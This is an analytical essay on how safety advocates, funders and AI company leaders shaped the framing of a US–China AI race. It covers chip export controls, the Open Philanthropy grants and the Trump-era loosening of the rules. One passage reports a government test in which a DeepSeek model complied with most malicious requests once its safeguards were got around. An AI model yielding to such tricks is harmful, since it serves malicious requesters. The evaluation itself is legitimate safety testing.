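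Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He joined the White House in March 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.92 million over three years. Together with an $8 million grant in January 2021, this brought CSET's total to $101.92 million. The chip papers had been public for about a year by August, so the foundation presumably knew what kind of advice it was funding.

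RAND's money came later. In April 2023 it received $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation. Another $10.5 million followed in October, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* shows that Matheny put some of it into a new center for research on China. Part of a $2.5 million gift in May 2025 went to the same center, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. These and three other gifts listed on the funders' websites total $32 million.

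The foundation also paid to place people in Washington. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists 15 fellows and a cost of $2,869,940 for that year's program. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits. The other five went to a senator's office, a Senate subcommittee, the Pentagon, the health department and the government's cybersecurity agency. The program then became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which received $11,837,990 from Good Ventures in 2023, according to the tax filings in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

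Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes a grant of $101,187 for experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to discuss how to keep military AI from causing an accidental war. CSET received about a thousand times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, since CSET studied many things besides China, and Open Philanthropy supported other work on shared dangers. But no grant for cooperation with China appears to have been close to the size of CSET's.

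### The argument for keeping a lead

Safety advocates who supported the controls saw them as compatible with safety. They argued that an American lead would allow more time for safety work, that having fewer competitors would make an agreement easier, and that governments could later use chips to check whether everyone was keeping to it.

The claim about time is the most intuitive. If American companies are 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, they can spend up to a year testing a dangerous model without losing their lead. Chip controls that widen the gap would then allow more testing and make everyone safer, including people in China.

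But a lead improves safety only if the leader slows down, and tying safety to winning gives it a reason to go faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing involves "a willingness to sacrifice some amount of safety" for an advantage. The lead over American rivals matters too. Suppose the top American company is 12 months ahead of China but only two months ahead of its nearest American rival. It can pause for only two months before that rival catches up, even if export controls extend its lead over China to 18 months. To use the extra time, American companies would have to agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them.

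Advocates can reply that they supported rules for American companies too, as RAND's work on the executive order shows. They can also argue that no president would accept a slowdown with China close behind. That is probably true, but it means a lead over China is valuable only when combined with domestic rules, which opponents could attack as a gift to China. Anyone who wins support for chip controls by stressing the race makes those rules harder to put in place.

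Timing is another problem for supporters of the controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* argues that strict controls make sense mainly if superintelligence is close. Developments in 2026 have disproved its claim that progress had reached a plateau, but the conditional argument still stands. Triolo adds that some supporters now admit the controls could take a decade to produce a clear American advantage, and many of them expect AGI much sooner. Supporters can answer that Chinese companies are already short of chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* agrees, though it blames limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

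To illustrate the argument about fewer competitors, suppose each developer has a 90 percent chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is about 35 percent with ten developers (0.9^10) and 73 percent with three (0.9^3).

But controls may also change the 90 percent. If one of the three remaining developers is Chinese, and the controls anger Beijing enough to cut that developer's chance to 50 percent, the overall chance falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41 percent, which erases most of the gain from having fewer competitors. These numbers are invented, but China did respond to the controls with hostility, restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Washington has also blacklisted several leading Chinese AI organizations, which Triolo says makes it harder for them to attend international AI conferences. Rhodium Group warns that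 a "cornered China" will look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

Supporters reply that the controls give the United States something to trade. Triolo's own proposals support this argument, because he suggests building trust by relaxing limits on chips for running AI models, and a government can only relax limits it has already imposed. But Jake Sullivan told The Wire China that strong controls on chips and chip-making equipment "should not be up for negotiation". If that was also his position in office, the controls could not be used in negotiations.

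The verification argument starts from the need to catch cheating on any AI treaty. Inspectors could compare the chips a country had bought with the chips in its declared data centers, or manufacturers could build in features that report where a chip is and how its owner is using it. Both methods are much easier if all the best chips come from a few known suppliers. Refusing to sell them to China encourages it to make its own, which would be harder for outsiders to count. Abhivardhan (2026) notes that Beijing has "doubled down" on its own chips. According to Triolo, even Eric Schmidt now more or less admits that the controls have sped up China's progress.

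In ChinaTalk, Chhabra answers that China's drive for self-sufficiency began when the first Trump administration took action against ZTE and Huawei. Liza Tobin, who worked on China policy at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that Beijing wants to be self-reliant but has not managed it in advanced AI chips. These are good replies to the claim that the controls backfired, but they do little to answer the concern about verification. A government that wanted to monitor Chinese AI through American chips would want China to keep buying them, as Khan's original plan would have allowed. Verification could still work with Chinese chips if Beijing agreed to inspections, as Moscow did when it let American inspectors check Soviet missiles, but the controls made such cooperation less likely.

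### How much of Triolo's charge holds up

The best evidence for Triolo's view concerns CSET, whose researchers later wrote their own proposals into policy. Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, told The Wire China that CSET and the National Security Commission on AI were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. But the two were not independent, because Matheny sat on the commission while running CSET.

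Even this doesn't show that the researchers changed what the president wanted. Former officials told The Wire China that Biden's team received instructions as early as the transition to start on equipment controls. Biden wanted the chip controls to be narrow, but he told his aides to "go for the jugular" in the broader technological competition with China. The administration was already determined to compete, and the CSET group gave it a particular way to do so.

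The evidence about money is much weaker. RAND's grants for work on technology and security began in April 2023, six months after the first controls, so the grants can't have caused those controls. They could have influenced the second round, as Matheny's remark suggests. None of Horizon's 2022 fellows went to the National Security Council or the Commerce Department. Later fellows did work on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another at the Commerce bureau that runs them. Senator Jim Banks had a Horizon fellow before he introduced the 2025 GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority for the best chips. His office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct its fellows' work.

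Critics also point out that Buchanan stayed on the payroll of Georgetown University, where CSET is based, while working at the White House. But the federal government reimbursed the university every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The article concedes that ties to CSET do not prove its donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic can't explain the chip papers either, because the papers came first.

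Open Philanthropy's money greatly increased the number of people in Washington who took advanced AI seriously, but it didn't determine what they said about China. Its beneficiaries disagree on the subject. Brookings, which hosted two of the 2022 fellows, later published the case for looser controls. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy, published the article on how Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race.

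Triolo is therefore largely right about policy, at least for the broad ban on chips. His claim is weaker if he means that these advocates gave Washington its competitive view of China, which both parties held before CSET opened. The advocates did help shape the AGI part of the frame, though mostly without intending to. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT three ideas became popular among policymakers: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Safety researchers had spent years developing these ideas to explain why AGI might be dangerous for everyone, but an official who already distrusted China could accept all three and conclude that the United States had to build AGI first.

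### If the advocates had stayed silent about chips

If CSET's researchers had written about other subjects in 2020, and nobody supported by Open Philanthropy had taken a position on chips, Washington would probably still have talked about a race and restricted some chip-making machines, but the ban on AI chips would have come later, in a weaker form, or not at all. Much the same would probably have happened if the CSET group had never joined the White House.

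The National Security Commission on AI is the obvious substitute for the CSET group, but it had asked only for tighter controls on equipment, even though Matheny was a member. Chris McGuire, who led research there, is a closer substitute. He told The Wire China that the commission's staff had realized that the United States had a choke point and that Trump had shown how to use it. McGuire also joined the Biden administration and might have pushed for a ban without the CSET group, but it is hard to say how much he would have achieved.

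If safety advocates had stayed silent on export controls, the belief that AGI would bring lasting dominance would have been almost unaffected, because officials could still have learned about it from Bostrom's work, company leaders or Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay. The one difference is that the conflict between racing and safety would have been easier to see. When people who feared AI also wanted to stay ahead of China, a senator could support the race and feel that safety was taken care of.

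### The advocates who rejected race talk

Some advocates had the same fears about AGI but drew a different conclusion. Katja Grace, whose survey of 2,778 AI researchers is among the largest, published an essay called *AI Is Not an Arms Race* in Time on May 31, 2023, a day after the statement on extinction. Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They can all get there if everyone walks carefully, but if one person sprints, the ice may break under everyone.

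Grace's point changes the game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to describe the race. In that game, a country that races alone gets 4, and one that holds back along with its rival gets 3. Suppose that racing alone also has a probability *p* of causing a disaster worth 0 to both sides. Racing alone is then worth 4 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 3 if *p* is above one-quarter. A country that expects its rival to hold back should then hold back too. If it expects its rival to race, it may still prefer to race, because holding back gets it 0 whether or not there is a disaster. Each country's choice now depends on what it expects the other to do, and talk of an inevitable race makes each expect the other to race.

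Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had been warning about race rhetoric since 2017. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also described a race, but one among companies. Groups such as PauseAI then campaigned publicly for a pause.

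So the choice was open to the supporters of chip controls, who worked in the same small field as these people and often knew them. In 2019, Open Philanthropy had itself warned against pursuing superiority. To make this case, someone only had to believe that an accident with AGI would hurt both countries, not that China was harmless.

Campaigners for a pause achieved very little in Washington. No major company paused in response to the letter, and Schmidt dismissed the proposal because he thought it would benefit China. But the campaigners never had CSET's money or access to officials. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has complained that many effective altruist institutions don't want to fund public campaigning for a pause because they could lose influence with AI companies. The campaign's failure is evidence that the race frame was hard to oppose from outside, but much weaker evidence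 about what a well-funded effort from inside could have done.

### The same money and access, with a different message

The closest thing to a test came in 2023, when people in Open Philanthropy's network used their access to warn about dangers to everyone. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes critics' fear that the network was making Congress too worried about extinction. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the extinction statement, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, said he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. After hearing testimony from Alstott and others, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul". A Democratic senator and a Republican senator included licensing in a proposed law.

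People with money and connections could therefore get Congress to listen to the shared-threat message. But Congress didn't pass a licensing law, and the executive order lasted only 15 months. The proposals also dealt mainly with regulating American companies. Advocates who wanted officials to negotiate with China had no organization comparable to CSET supporting them.

Suppose Open Philanthropy had used its $55 million in 2019 to start a center on the dangers AI posed to both the United States and China. By Biden's inauguration, the center could have had two years of research on verification, contacts with Chinese scientists, and several people ready to join the White House. CSET's experience with chips suggests how valuable such preparation can be. An administration that had hired these people might well have offered talks on AI when it imposed the controls, instead of more than a year later.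 Beijing could still have refused, and Biden would almost certainly have restricted some exports anyway.

The center would probably have had less access if it had mainly promoted cooperation with China. Open Philanthropy backed Matheny partly because defense and intelligence leaders respected him, and such a center would probably have lost some of that respect. Arguing for both a lead over China and an early agreement with it would have been much safer in Washington in 2021. Matheny and his colleagues were better placed to make that case than Grace or the pause campaigners. But when Biden's team was taking shape, the detailed plans they had ready were for controlling chips.

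## Would Washington have seen an AGI race if company leaders had spoken differently?

The leaders of the AI companies could get a meeting with almost anyone in Washington, and they knew more about AI than the officials they met. Two of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had also warned publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. Company leaders were therefore better placed than anyone else to persuade officials that AGI threatened both the United States and China.

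Amodei and Altman were both at OpenAI in 2017, but they already talked about China very differently. That year Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could be disastrous for safety. Altman began telling American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to New Yorker reporting summarized in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up and, when officials asked for a source, answered, "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program. One official who looked into it concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

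Page Hedley, then a policy adviser at OpenAI, presented the company's leaders with ways to avoid a global arms race in AI. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, Greg Brockman, now the company's president, responded by suggesting that OpenAI could play world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous", but former employees stand by it. Nothing came of the idea. Hedley recalled that Altman always gave more weight to the risk of upsetting employees than to the risk of a war between great powers.

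### What the companies asked for

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made the first public version of the argument in 2018, about technologies such as facial recognition rather than AGI. He was testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, and he wanted Congress to regulate lightly. He said that restricting American work on these technologies would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer points out that two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

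Military contractors wanted the government to spend more. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. Palantir later won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022.

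The companies building the most capable models were slower to talk this way in public. Werner notes that their early announcements stressed benefits to all of humanity and risks to human safety, but that over the two years to August 2024 the companies increasingly described AI as a zero-sum game. In 2023 Altman told senators he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". In written testimony that July, Amodei sorted the dangers of AI into near-term, medium-term and long-term.

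The change was plain by June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*. He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy so that the United States could reach superintelligence before China. Like the safety advocates who backed chip controls, he argued that a lead would allow time for safety work. It would give the country "room to maneuver" and let it negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

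Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in this plan. Aschenbrenner assumed that China would not start a war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence first, and that Washington would still care about a safety regime after winning the race. He feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly on it could also help a dictator in the United States. Soon after publishing the essay, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. By 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion.

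Altman followed in July with an op-ed in The Washington Post. He presented a choice between AI shaped by democracies and AI shaped by authoritarian governments, and called for public-private investment in infrastructure. In October Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. It also proposed an "entente strategy", which Amodei credited to a draft from RAND. A group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and deny rivals the chips to do the same, which required allied governments to coordinate their chip controls. The democracies would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for joining, while keeping a military advantage over those that refused.

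In January 2025, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan for the government. When the success of DeepSeek's R1 model shook the stock market that month, Amodei wrote a second essay. He thought the chip controls now mattered even more, though NBC DFW reported that he did not regard DeepSeek's researchers "themselves as adversaries". He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China couldn't get them, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI. And because AI can help build better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially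 Important*).

That describes a decisive strategic advantage. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that China could steal the first such models. A reader replied that China might still lack the chips to run them at a useful scale. Amodei grew blunter over the following year. At Davos in January 2026, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026).

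OpenAI made a much longer list of requests in March 2025, when the White House invited comments on its planned AI strategy. Its submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, from faster construction of data centers to greater use of AI by the government. It even cited competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training material. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the submission's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Altman had offered intelligence officials a secret that they could check, whereas the submission relied on China's public ambitions, which nobody disputed. However, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) called the story of a race to AGI powerful but misleading.

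Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, imagines one future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and pulling away, and another in which they are only a few months ahead. To reach the first, Anthropic asked the government to close gaps in the chip controls, including the one that lets Chinese companies use American chips in foreign data centers. It also asked for action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and for continued support for exports of American AI. It favored safety talks with Chinese experts but did not include them in its requests, and it said they would go best if the United States had a large lead.

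Anthropic avoided calling the competition with China a race, because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won. But it also argued that more computing power produces better algorithms, and that these produce "a durable lead in AI itself". David Sacks did nearly the opposite, keeping the word "race" but dropping the idea that the first country to AGI would dominate the rest.

The document also warned that if the two countries were neck and neck, companies would rush out models without proper safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. Amodei had given the same danger as his reason to avoid a race in 2017, but by 2026 his company was using it as a reason to get far ahead in one.

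### China as an argument against regulation

Companies that cared little about AGI also invoked China, in their case to oppose regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill, arguing that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his stated objection was that it covered only the largest models.

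The campaign then spread to other states and to elections. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would help China "surge ahead". In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political action committee, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that would give China "global AI superiority".

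Abiri calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that the country which moves fastest will stay ahead, that regulation slows companies a great deal, and that the extra speed makes the country safer. The first assumption has the clearest evidence against it. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, so giving up safety rules might gain a lead that lasts only a few months. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often encourage innovation, though much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation and may not apply to AI.

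The argument about losing to China was a bad one, and it had a mixed record in Congress. In May 2025 the House voted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, after supporters said that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The vote shows little about what members thought of the ban, because it was one provision in an enormous budget bill. The ban never became law, even though the companies that wanted it had money, a sympathetic White House and a popular argument about China.

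### Two studies of the messaging

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), the paper behind Transformer's article, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the source for most of this history. It traces how the technology industry used the China story from 2017 onward and which policies the industry was promoting at the time. People used the same story to argue for chip controls, military contracts and lighter regulation, and they often stood to gain from what they were asking for.

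This history of what companies said is good evidence of motive but weaker evidence of influence, because it doesn't show what officials would have thought otherwise. The Pentagon asked for more money for AI while Palantir and Scale were lobbying for an increase, but Eric Schmidt's commission was also pushing for one. To isolate the effect of the lobbying, researchers would need to compare officials who heard it with similar officials who didn't, or find private records of someone changing their mind.

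*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines what companies told legislators directly. It covers six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach divided the transcripts into statements and grouped these by theme. Industry witnesses and senators repeatedly expressed three ideas: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values and interests, an idea Leach calls "AI nationalism".

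Leach concludes that industry representatives laid out these ideas and senators then took them up, but the order of the quotations doesn't support this. The main example of a senator adopting AI nationalism is Chris Coons, who said at the first hearing that China wanted AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party. William Dally of Nvidia and Rijul Gupta of Deep Media, the industry witnesses Leach quotes on competition with other countries, didn't testify until the third and fifth hearings. Dally also said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image two hearings earlier. Senators could have picked up these ideas from companies in private or from the press, but they could equally have formed them on their own.

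The study is more useful as a record of what people were saying about China then. The passages that Leach quotes under AI nationalism concern values, open markets and the American lead in technology, and none mentions AGI. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away and doubted that anyone would pause, but he blamed a "gold rush" among developers and did not mention China. At least in these quotations, senators in 2023 discussed both China and superhuman AI but did not yet connect them.

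### Snyder's theory of exaggerated threats

Companies have exaggerated foreign dangers before. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder asked why great powers so often expand further than is good for them. His answer starts with unequal stakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exaggerating a threat earns five companies $1 billion each and costs 130 million households $60 each. The country loses $2.8 billion overall, but each company still gains $1 billion by promoting the threat, while a household that loses only $60 has little reason to spend time disputing it.

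The groups with the most to gain also tend to know the most about the subject, which makes their claims hard to check. They also trade support with one another. In Germany before the First World War, heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, and landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which angered Russia. Each group backed the other's project, and Germany ended up with more enemies than either had intended. Over time, leaders can also come to believe stories that they or their predecessors first told for advantage, which Snyder calls blowback.

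Rendall and colleagues think that the AI industry's lobbying resembles Snyder's cases, and they are clearly right about the stakes. The resemblance is weaker on information. AI companies know far more than officials about their own unreleased models and how fast the technology is improving, but they don't know more than the intelligence agencies about the Chinese government. Officials could investigate Altman's claim about a secret Chinese program, and they dismissed it. Very few people in government could have judged Amodei's claim that AI would surpass almost everyone within two years. Snyder's theory therefore explains the companies' influence over beliefs about AGI much better than their influence over beliefs about China.

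The companies did not trade support as neatly as the German landowners and industrialists did. Anthropic wanted strict limits on chip sales, while Nvidia called such limits "misguided" and said that America wins by selling its technology to the world. But both said they were helping the United States to beat China, so a senator who heard from them would have learned that the industry agreed the country was in a contest with China, even though it disagreed about chip sales.

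A more serious objection is that some of these leaders meant what they said. NonZero Newsletter judges Amodei's hostility to the Chinese government to be more sincere and less opportunistic than Altman's. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic had almost never lost a corporate contract to a Chinese model, so fear of losing sales is not an obvious motive, though the company would still benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Anthropic also has evidence to cite. It reported that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In tests by a US government center, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

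A sincere person can still be wrong. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* cites a critic's complaint that Amodei never discusses the security dilemma, which would be a mistake rather than a lie. Rendall and colleagues also accept that some promoters of the race probably believe in it, while others may be exaggerating on purpose.

Snyder's theory allows for both sincere believers and opportunists. Investors and officials reward whoever makes the argument they find useful, and those who believe it often make it best. But someone who sincerely feared Chinese AGI might have changed course after hearing a better argument, such as the one Amodei himself had made in 2017, while an opportunist would have changed only if Washington had started rewarding something else.

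The theory also makes it harder to blame particular executives. If companies spoke as they did because exaggeration was profitable, another chief executive with the same investors would have faced the same temptation. In Snyder's version, "Silicon Valley sold Washington a race" is mostly a claim about the industry's incentives rather than its leaders' choices.

### Who else would have said it?

Company leaders could have spoken differently. Altman and Amodei were both warning about general dangers in 2023, and each controlled what his own company published. But keeping to that message would have been harder than starting with it, because a chief executive who says that AGI might kill everyone has to explain why the company is building it anyway. Competition with China offers an explanation, since it implies that stopping would only hand the technology to someone worse. Without that explanation,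 a leader would have faced difficult questions from employees, investors and Congress.

Even so, Anthropic could have supported chip controls and also formally asked Washington to open talks with Beijing on AI safety. It already said it favored such talks, so adding the request would have been a small step.

Washington didn't need Altman or Amodei to hear AI described as a race, because many others could have described it that way and most already were. In 2017 the consulting firm Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest over AI to the space race. In 2019 Mark Esper, the defense secretary, cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military. Karp, Wang and Andreessen all had their own reasons to talk about China. Within days of DeepSeek's release in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's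 Democratic leader, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*).

The idea that the race was for AGI could have come from far fewer sources. Military contractors could sell drones and targeting software without anyone believing in superintelligence. Investors who wanted lighter regulation had good reason to play the idea down, since a technology that could take over the world would seem to need regulation. Nvidia had an even stronger reason, because officials who expected the first country with AGI to dominate the rest would not want China to have Nvidia's chips. People who had worked at a company building AGI were far better placed to convince a skeptical official that it was only a few years away.

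Altman, Amodei and Aschenbrenner had all worked at OpenAI, where they learned much of what they believed about AI progress. Officials who heard similar forecasts from all three might have thought that three independent sources agreed. If this small community had described AGI differently, few outsiders would have had both the credibility and the motive to argue that it was a race with China. Any one member of the community was easier to replace. If Aschenbrenner had never written his essay, Amodei would still have published his entente proposal in October 2024.

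The Cairo Review dates the worry about China getting to AGI first to 2021 and 2022. If that is right, some officials also held this view before any of these essays, and company leaders can't have introduced it to Biden's chip experts in 2024. They may have contributed earlier, through the research on scaling laws that impressed Ben Buchanan. A different message in 2024 wouldn't have changed that research, but it could have affected the many other officials and legislators who had never read a technical paper and learned about AGI from essays, hearings and the news.

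### Did they create the demand or respond to it?

The timing suggests that on China, company leaders mostly followed Washington. Altman's 2017 pitch did not win OpenAI billions in government money. Congress made competition with China a priority in 2018 for reasons that had little to do with AI companies, and the Biden administration restricted chip sales to China in 2022, before OpenAI and Anthropic regularly talked about China in public. By the time OpenAI raised China in every proposal it sent the White House, doing so was an obvious way to lobby.

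Company leaders also drew on the credibility of others. Shortly before the DeepSeek essay, Amodei argued for stronger chip controls in an op-ed written with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, also suggested stronger controls on the day the essay came out, as McKay notes in *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*. Amodei was addressing a government already inclined to be suspicious of China.

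Company leaders were more often ahead of Washington on AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea into the mainstream in June 2024. Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended such a program to Congress. This sequence doesn't prove that the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner, and Michael Kuiken said his reason was the risk of a Chinese surprise. But that risk also applies to missiles, submarines and much else, so somebody had to persuade the commission that AGI should come first.

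The comparison with the Manhattan Project did not have to lead to a race, either. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond published an essay in Politico titled *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. A government that took AGI seriously could have used the comparison to justify safety work or a race, but by late 2024 the race had much better-known advocates.

### If they had kept to the message of 2023

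The smallest useful counterfactual is one in which Altman and Amodei kept talking as they did in 2023, and Aschenbrenner wrote about the danger of losing control of AI without making China central. Everything else stays the same, including the chip controls, both parties' hostility to China, and the lobbying by Palantir, Scale and Andreessen Horowitz.

People would have talked about a race with China in almost the same way. Schumer would still have invoked Sputnik, and Meta's allies would still have run their advertisements. Policy would not have changed much at first, because the main chip controls were already two years old and the campaign against regulation depended on other companies. But the commission's 2024 recommendation for an AGI program would have been much less likely, and so would the spread of the belief that whoever reached AGI first would keep its advantage for good.

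Even if company leaders had not mentioned China, officials who distrusted Beijing might still have used their warnings as a reason to race, just as they could have used the safety researchers' ideas. To prevent that, the leaders would have had to argue openly that neither country could win, because whoever built superintelligence first might not be able to control it.

Some of the race's best-known promoters understood this. In 2025 Wang and Eric Schmidt wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. They compared an AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warned that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. If several powers did so, they wrote, the result would be "global Russian roulette". That same year, Wang used a newspaper to tell a new president that America must win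 the AI war. He could have published the warning there instead.

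## Why did the race language survive a change of president when the policy did not?

When Donald Trump returned to the White House on January 20, 2025, nearly all the senior officials who had designed Biden's chip policy left the government. If the race framing had depended on them, it should have faded, whereas if it came from pressures that any administration would face, their successors should have kept it. This is only a partial test, because company leaders and most members of Congress kept their jobs.

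The race language continued in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints much of the plan, with comments from the think tank's researchers. The plan opens with a sentence about a race for global dominance, and the administration then compares the contest to the space race and promises Americans a "roadmap to victory". But the administration now described a different prize. It wrote that whoever had "the largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. That describes a market leader, which need not be the first country to build AGI.

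### What happened to the chip rules

Biden's diffusion rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world, was due to take effect on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department also objected that the rule gave dozens of countries second-tier status. That month the administration announced plans to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025).

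Policy on chip sales to China changed direction faster. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within Biden's limits. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The administration then announced a 15 percent fee on them.

On December 8, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, this time for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. Until then the bureau had presumed it would refuse such sales. It now decides case by case, provided that an independent American laboratory tests the chips, the buyer screens its own customers, and the sales do not delay American orders.

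The rule also caps shipments of each chip to China at half the number shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia ships a million H200s for American use, it can send up to 500,000 to China, which would then have a third of the combined total. This is much closer to the "sliding scale" of keeping China a little behind, which Jake Sullivan rejected in 2022, than to keeping as large a lead as possible.

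Few of the chips reached China. By May 11, 2026, the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. But in July Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China.

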